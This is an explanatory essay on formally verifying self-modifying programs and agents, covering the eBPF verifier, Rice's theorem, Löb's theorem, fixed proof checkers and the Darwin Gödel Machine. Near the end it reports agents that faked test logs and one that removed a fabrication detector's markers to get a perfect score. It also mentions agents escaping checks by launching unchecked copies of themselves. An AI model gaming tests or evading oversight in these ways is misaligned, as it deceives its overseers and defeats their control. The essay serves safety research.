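Wrongly accepting a program is more serious than the inconvenience of wrongly rejecting one, because it can let a dangerous program into the kernel. Suppose a program uses a register to choose one of eight array entries, numbered 0 to 7. If the verifier calculates that the register is at most 7 when it can also be 8, it will accept the program even though it can read or overwrite memory beyond the array. *Improved Tristate Multiplication With Formalization in Rocq* (2026) notes that researchers have found bugs in the part of the verifier that calculates the range of values a register can hold, and have used formal methods to correct them.

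A framework called Agni has since proved that the verifier's arithmetic, logical and branch operations are sound, most recently for a test version of Linux 7.1. These proofs show that the descriptions the verifier calculates never leave out a possible value. They assume that the descriptions represent at least one value to begin with, so they didn't reveal the problem with impossible branches.

The proof also doesn't cover the kernel's JIT compiler, which can translate a program into machine code after the verifier accepts it. An error in that translation could make a safe program unsafe. Researchers have applied formal methods to the compiler too.

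### Reusing predicates after a change

The eBPF verifier uses the same kinds of description for every program. A tool that searches for predicates can prove more specific properties, but repeating the search after every change is slow. Most changes affect only part of a program, so many of the old predicates may still be useful.

*Reusing Precisions for Efficient Regression Verification* (Beyer, Löwe and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of this on 1,119 revisions of 59 Linux drivers. The drivers were checked against six rules about locks, memory and other resources, using the predicate analysis in CPAchecker. After each check, the tool saved its predicates in a file, about one kilobyte on average, and used them to start checking the next revision. The table compares this with starting each check without saved predicates.

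| | Starting from nothing | Reusing predicates |
|---|---|---|
| Refinements | 80,280 | 5,034 |
| Processor time | 130,000 seconds | 40,000 seconds |
| Checks completed, out of 4,193 | 4,001 | 4,057 |

The savings were uneven. Only 77 of the 259 combinations of driver and rule ran at least twice as fast. Two combinations, both for the spinlock rule, accounted for about a third of the total time saved. Reuse helps most when the first search for predicates is long.

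Reuse also worked after fairly large changes. Consecutive revisions differed by 688 lines on average, partly because the count included changes to shared kernel files. When Beyer and colleagues used only every fourth revision, the average difference rose to 1,579 lines, but the average speed-up fell only from a factor of 3.7 to 3.2.

An outdated predicate, like any useless one, can only waste time, but an old invariant may no longer be true, so the tool has to check it again. If a programmer changes the original counter to add 4 instead of 2, "x is even" is still an inductive invariant, and a solver can confirm this without any search. If the programmer changes it to add 3, the counter still never reaches 7, but evenness no longer helps prove this, and the proof needs the predicate "x is a multiple of 3" instead.

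Real revisions can make predicates useless in several ways:

- If a programmer renames a variable, predicates that use the old name no longer apply.
- If the tool stores predicates by function, moving code to another function separates it from its predicates.
- If the tool stores them by position in the program, even an unrelated new statement can shift the code away from them.
- If the new code depends on new facts, the tool has to find new predicates. In one driver, two successive revisions each needed one more predicate refinement, but reuse avoided the 27 or 28 that the tool would otherwise have repeated.

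An error in the previous revision also limits reuse. The tool stops when it finds the error, so it may not have collected all the predicates a proof needs. One driver had a locking error in several revisions. When the tool then checked a correct revision, it still needed 16 refinements, compared with 43 when starting from scratch.

Reusing old predicates occasionally made a check much slower. For one driver and rule, the average check took about five times as long with reuse, but reuse also let the tool finish checking 18 revisions instead of 11.

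Overall, a completed check took about 10 seconds with reuse and 32 seconds without it. Either is fast enough for a driver that changes every few months. A JIT compiler may change its code many times a second, which is too often to run a new check each time, so it needs a proof that covers the changes in advance.

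## Agents that can replace any part of themselves

The programs in the previous section all keep some part fixed. A JIT compiler rewrites its machine code but not the bytecode it translates, and a program loaded into the Linux kernel can't rewrite the eBPF verifier. An agent that can replace any part of itself might change its planning code, its data structures, its learned weights or the check on its own updates.

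### No check accepts exactly the safe successors

Suppose the agent may propose any program as its successor, and a successor is safe if it never reaches x = 7. By Rice's theorem, no check can accept exactly the safe successors. To see why, let G be a safe and useful successor. Take any program P that doesn't use x, and build a new successor that does everything G does while running P in the background, and sets x to 7 if P ever stops. The new successor is safe exactly when P never stops, so a check that accepted exactly the safe successors would solve the halting problem.

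Any sound check, meaning one that never accepts an unsafe successor, fails to accept some safe ones, even if it is allowed to run forever on unsafe successors. We can recognise an unsafe successor by running it until the error appears. If the check eventually accepted every safe successor, we could run the check and the successor side by side and always learn whether the successor is safe, which is impossible. The check must miss infinitely many safe successors, because we could fix a finite number of misses by adding them to the check as a list.

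This limits the agent less than it seems to. The successor with P in the background may be impossible to approve, but the agent can submit G by itself and get the same benefit. The theorem shows that a sound check must reject some ways of writing an improvement, but it doesn't rule out an acceptable version of the same improvement.

For many safety properties, there is a general way to write an acceptable version. We add a guard that calculates each new value of x in advance and stops the program if it would be 7. One short proof covers every guarded successor. If the original successor was safe, the guard never stops it, so the guarded version behaves the same but runs somewhat slower. The update check then only has to confirm that the program contains the guard. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because containing the guard is a property of the program's text. But this works only if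 the guard can detect the error before it happens, if stopping is safe (it isn't for an aircraft), and if the successor can't remove the guard.

### A claimed proof that general AI can't stay certified

In the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) draws a much stronger conclusion. He models self-modification as a function that turns each program into its next version. He assumes that this function depends only on what a program computes, that it makes at least one safe program unsafe, and that a program that never answers is unsafe and stays so. He then uses Rice's theorem to prove, correctly, that no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next update will preserve its safety status.

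He infers that a lasting certificate is possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, which in his terms is no longer general. This doesn't follow. For example, suppose a program is safe if it answers 0 to input 0. Each update adds 2 to the program's answers to all other inputs. If the answer to input 1 was odd, the update also changes the answer to input 0 to 1; otherwise that answer stays the same. This update meets the theorem's conditions, including that it makes some safe programs unsafe, such as one that answers 3 to input 1. But a safe program that answers 2 to input 1 stays safe after every update, even though its behaviour keeps changing.

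Suppose the initial program answers 0 to input 0 and 2 to every other input. The statement "it answers 0 to input 0 and an even number to input 1" is true at the start, and every update preserves it. The program therefore stays safe forever, although its behaviour changes with every update. Like Rice's theorem, this theorem does not rule out a proof about a particular program.

Another theorem in the preprint covers any check that tests a program on finitely many inputs and accepts it whenever all its answers are right. Gumbau Mezquita calls such a check "faithful". For each one, he constructs a series of versions that answer correctly on the tested inputs and wrongly on all others, so every version passes the check despite being unsafe.

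The faithfulness condition excludes conservative checks, such as those that reject any program without a proof, even one that passes every test. The preprint argues in a separate proposition that unfaithful checks add no trust, because they either accept nothing or reject some safe program. But the rejected program is only known to be correct on the tested inputs, so it may not be safe. Even if it is, rejecting it is a false alarm, which makes the check less useful but gives no reason to doubt the programs it accepts.

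Part of the result holds even without the condition. If a check accepts a program based only on finitely many of its answers, it will also accept another program that gives those same answers but fails on other inputs. This is a good argument against certifying an agent by tests alone. It doesn't apply to checks that analyze the code, such as the parity check on the rewritable counter.

In the preprint, Gumbau Mezquita also argues that an adequate supervisor of a general AI system must itself be a general, self-modifying AI system, which then needs its own supervisor. However, checking a proof can take far less ability than finding it, and a proof checker doesn't need to modify itself. Gumbau Mezquita does accept the weaker, well-supported conclusion that developers can restrict the permitted updates or require a proof with each one, with some loss of capability or some delay.

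### Predicates that no longer describe the agent

The guard and the parity check both refer to x, but a successor may not have that variable. Suppose the counter's next version stores half the old value in a variable y and adds 1 to y at each step. The predicate "x is even" now refers to a variable that doesn't exist, and "y is even" is false after one step. The new version is still correct, and the proof is easy once we know that x = 2y, because 2y cannot equal 7 for any integer y.

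Somebody has to supply that translation, and the agent can't be free to choose it. If the agent could declare that x is 0 whatever the value of y, every successor would pass. So the property should refer to something that no version can redefine, such as the signal the program sends to a motor. The agent may then propose new predicates and a new invariant for each version, since a solver can check them. But if the successor works in a completely different way, the search for predicates has to start again.

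*Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) distinguishes five things a learning agent may change: its learning procedure, its representation of the problem, its architecture, the computing platform, and the rule by which it selects changes. The paper proposes a check, usable with many kinds of representation and architecture, that accepts a change only if the error on a separate set of examples falls by a chosen margin and the new model's capacity stays below a cap. Capacity here means the largest number of examples that a family of models can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "yes if x is at least a" have capacity 1, because they can label one number either way but can't label the smaller of two numbers "yes" and the larger "no".

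For a ReLU network, the number of weights gives an upper bound on capacity, so the check needs no information about what the neurons represent. Wang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every accepted change lowers the true average error by at least the margin. This probability doesn't fall as the number of changes grows. However, the check rejects good models above the cap, and it assumes future examples come from the same distribution as the test examples. It also limits only the average error, so an agent that does something disastrous once in a million cases could still pass.

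### Why new weights leave no small difference to check

When a programmer edits one function, a verification tool can often keep its proofs about the others. But a training step usually changes almost every weight in a network slightly, and each output may depend on almost all of the weights.

A network might consist of 100 layers in a chain, each with one neuron that multiplies its input by 1. If the network's input lies between 0 and 1, so does its output, which meets a limit of 2. If training raises every weight to 1.01, the largest output becomes 1.01^100, or about 2.7, which exceeds the limit. Each layer changed by only 1%, and re-checking any one of them alone would not reveal the problem.

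A proof that leaves some margin still holds after a small enough change. If the weights rise only to 1.001, the output stays below 1.11. In a large network, however, a bound that covers all small changes has to allow for every one of them pushing the output in the worst direction, so it is often too pessimistic to be useful. If training changes only the last few layers, the bounds on the earlier neurons stay valid. Otherwise, the tool has to recalculate the bounds for the whole network. The old result may help the tool choose where to split the problem into cases, but it is no longer a proof.

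### Löb's theorem

If the agent can also replace its update check, it has to establish that the new check is reliable. *Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015) studies how an agent could reason reliably about a successor far more intelligent than itself. The agent can't work out all the successor's actions in advance, since if it could, it would hardly need the successor. It has to rely on a general argument, such as "the successor acts only when it has a proof that the action is safe".

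Löb's theorem, proved by the logician Martin Löb, makes this argument difficult. Let T be a consistent formal system that has clearly stated axioms and can express ordinary arithmetic. If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T also proves φ. So T can prove that a statement is true if T proves it only when T can prove the statement itself.

The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which is that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency:

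1. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ".
2. Add "not φ" to T as an axiom. The enlarged system proves that T does not prove φ.
3. If T does not prove φ, then adding "not φ" can't produce a contradiction. The enlarged system can carry out this reasoning, so it proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged system is inconsistent. "Not φ" therefore contradicts T, which means that T proves φ.

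Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, showed what this means for an agent that wants to build a successor like itself. They call the result the Löbian obstacle:

1. Agent A takes an action only if it has a proof in T that the action is safe.
2. A considers building agent B, which follows the same rule and also uses T.
3. From B's code, A can prove that if B takes an action b, then T proves that b is safe.
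4. To conclude that b really is safe, A needs the statement "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe".
5. By Löb's theorem, T proves this statement only for actions that T can already prove safe.

So before building B, A would have to prove that every action B might take is safe. The general argument doesn't work, and A has to reject a successor that uses the same standard of proof as A.

One way round this is for each agent to use a stronger system than its successor. Kumar and Fallenstein (2017), in *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, call this descending trust. If system T100 can prove that T99 is reliable, T99 can prove the same of T98, and so on down to T0, the agent can replace itself 100 times. But each replacement uses a weaker system, and eventually no more replacements are possible.

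### Keeping the checker out of reach

The obstacle disappears if the agent can't replace its checker. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) gives the example of an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. Each version must come with a proof that it is safe until the next replacement. A simple text comparison confirms that the replacement mechanism, including the proof checker, is unchanged.

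The designers have to establish just once that the checker accepts only valid proofs and that the conclusions of those proofs are true. They do this from outside the system, using assumptions that the checker's own logic may be unable to prove. No version has to prove that its own logic is sound, so step 4 of the obstacle never arises. The system is safe by induction, since each version is safe until it hands over to the next.

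The drawback is that the agent can never improve the checker, whether by repairing an error, adopting stronger axioms or rewriting it for a new kind of processor. The safety property also has to rule out ways of acting without the checker. For example, an agent could evade the check without replacing the checker by starting an unchecked copy of itself on another computer.

The theorem prover Milawa relaxes this restriction. It lets a user replace the whole proof checker, given a proof that the old checker could prove everything the new one accepts. A replacement can therefore be faster or accept shorter proofs, but it can't prove anything new. Löb's theorem doesn't block the required proof, which compares the two checkers without requiring either to prove that its conclusions are true. Fallenstein and Kumar also mention a proof that the original Milawa is sound, down to its machine code.

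### The suggester and the verifier

Kumar and Fallenstein planned to build an agent that could replace its checker too. It would run in Botworld, a simulated grid where robots can inspect, destroy, build and program other robots. The agent's suggester, which can be as complicated as necessary, proposes an action with a proof that the action is no worse than a default. A small verifier checks the proof. The agent takes the proposed action if the proof is valid and the default otherwise. An error in the suggester can therefore waste an opportunity but can't make the agent do worse than the default.

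The hard case is a proposal to replace the whole robot with a new one of the same design. The proof then has to show that whatever the new verifier accepts will be good enough, which leads back to the Löbian obstacle. One proposed solution, called model polymorphism, uses stronger and stronger assumptions about infinite sets, such as the assumption that inaccessible cardinals exist. An inaccessible cardinal is an infinite size so large that the sets below it satisfy all the usual axioms of set theory. Those axioms, if consistent, can't prove that one exists.

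Fallenstein and Kumar showed in the proof assistant HOL4 that if we assume one such cardinal exists, we can trust proofs in ordinary higher-order logic. If we assume two, one inside the other, we can trust proofs that assume one, and so on. Used directly, this would be another form of descending trust. They avoid this by requiring the same proof for every successor, which must show that for every number t, if t nested cardinals exist, the successor and all later versions will stay safe for t updates.

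To show that the present version is safe for t + 1 updates, we need to show that its successor is safe for t. The successor's proof shows this if we can trust proofs that assume t nested cardinals, and we can if we assume t + 1. Because the number of cardinals rises with the number of updates, each version can require exactly the same proof of the next. The whole argument needs t nested cardinals for every t, which follows from the existence of a larger cardinal, called a Mahlo cardinal, that set theorists often assume exists.

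Fallenstein and Kumar automated these proofs with about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of proof script. The Botworld agent, a robot in a toy world with exact rules, was harder. By 2017, they had a formal model of Botworld and part of a correctness proof for the agent, but not a finished theorem prover for it to use. The time needed to build the proofs also grew faster than the number of definitions in them. Kumar estimated that the agent would take another four person-years, on top of the more than 25 that had already gone into the underlying tools.

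*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with the observation that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities instead of logic. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would preserve themselves, but the paper sketches some basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility.

Yudkowsky started with proofs because independent risks add up over many changes. If each change has a 1% chance of causing disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 100 changes is 63%. A chain of proofs has no such risk at each step if the axioms are true, though all the proofs fail together if the axioms are false. In the discussion of the tiling paper, a critic objected that AI could take so many forms that work on this form was unlikely to matter. Yudkowsky replied that a precise model, even a wrong one, lets researchers state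 exactly what they can't yet do.

### From proofs to benchmarks

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described an agent that changes any part of its code as soon as it proves that the change is useful. Its initial software includes axioms that describe the hardware, the software itself, what is known about the environment, and a utility function to maximise. A proof searcher goes through possible proofs until it finds one showing that a particular rewrite will increase utility. The rewrite may replace or even destroy the proof searcher.

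According to *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007), each such change is globally optimal, because the machine must first prove that making the change now is better than continuing to look for another. The change is optimal according to the axioms, so a mistake in their description of the environment can make a harmful change provably useful. The Löbian obstacle also applies if the proof depends on later rewrites being good and the new version will justify them in the same logic. The machine may also be unable to prove that a change is useful in a reasonable time, even when it is. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that no feasible implementation was found until powerful language-model agents arrived.

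Later implementations dropped the proof requirement. *Darwin Godel Machine* (Zhang et al., 2025) describes a coding agent, built on a language model, that edits its own code and is then tested on benchmarks. The system keeps an archive of working agents and repeatedly chooses some to modify, so an agent with a mediocre score can still have a successful descendant. The language model's weights don't change. Instead, the agents make changes such as improving their file-editing tools or generating several solutions and choosing between them.

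The share of problems solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, which consists of real faults in open-source software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. But some agents learned to score well without doing the work. One wrote a fake log of tests it had supposedly run and passed. When the researchers asked the system to reduce such fabrications, one version got a perfect score without solving the problem by removing the markers that their detector relied on.

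The detector was outside the agent, but the markers were in code the agent could edit. The guard on x has the same weakness if a successor can change x without the guard detecting the change. In a proof-based system, the equivalent error would be a property that refers to the agent's log instead of the tests it actually ran.

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps one part fixed, the process that maintains the archive and chooses parents, though Zhang and colleagues suggest letting agents change it in future. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* reports that two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, go further and can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes another, Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while it works on a software problem.

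AI companies now use their models to help develop new ones. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, refers to recent models' ability to accelerate their own development. Such a model may help write the code that trains its successor, and the training produces new weights. A proof about the code would cover how the training runs, but not how the resulting model behaves.

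### Compilers as a test case

A 2026 proposal is to study safe self-improvement on compilers, which translate programs into machine code. A compiler is itself a program, so it can translate itself. Its definition of correctness is also unusually clear, because the translation must behave as the original does. If we prove this for a compiler and it then compiles its own source code, the theorem applies to the result and, by induction, to every later generation.

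CakeML, a verified compiler, compiles itself in this way. CompCert, the best-known verified compiler, can't, because it translates C but isn't written in C. Ken Thompson showed in 1984 that the danger is real when he described a compiler that secretly adds a back door to another program and copies the trick into every new version of itself, without leaving any sign in either program's source code. A correctness proof that extends to the compiler's machine code would rule this out.

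But compiling the same source code repeatedly produces little improvement. The compiler and its first self-compiled version behave identically, so if they are deterministic, they translate the source into the same machine code, and the second generation is an exact copy of the first. The proposal allows further improvement by having the compiler search many possible translations in parallel. If the search has a time limit, a faster compiler can try more of them and may find a better translation of itself.

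This freedom can let information leak. A compiler that serves several customers could reveal one customer's code to another through its choice between equally correct translations, or through the time it takes to answer. The ordinary definition of correctness allows both. The suggested remedy is to define a set of acceptable behaviours, each fully determined and known to be safe, and let the system choose one of them only once.

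Compilers are useful for finding such gaps in a specification and for measuring how much work the proofs take. They also avoid the hardest parts of the problem, because the programming language gives "correct" the same meaning in every generation, whatever data structures the compiler uses, and the proof assistant isn't one of the parts being replaced. An improvement that goes beyond a better search, such as a new kind of optimisation, changes the compiler's source code, so somebody has to prove the new source correct before the induction can continue.
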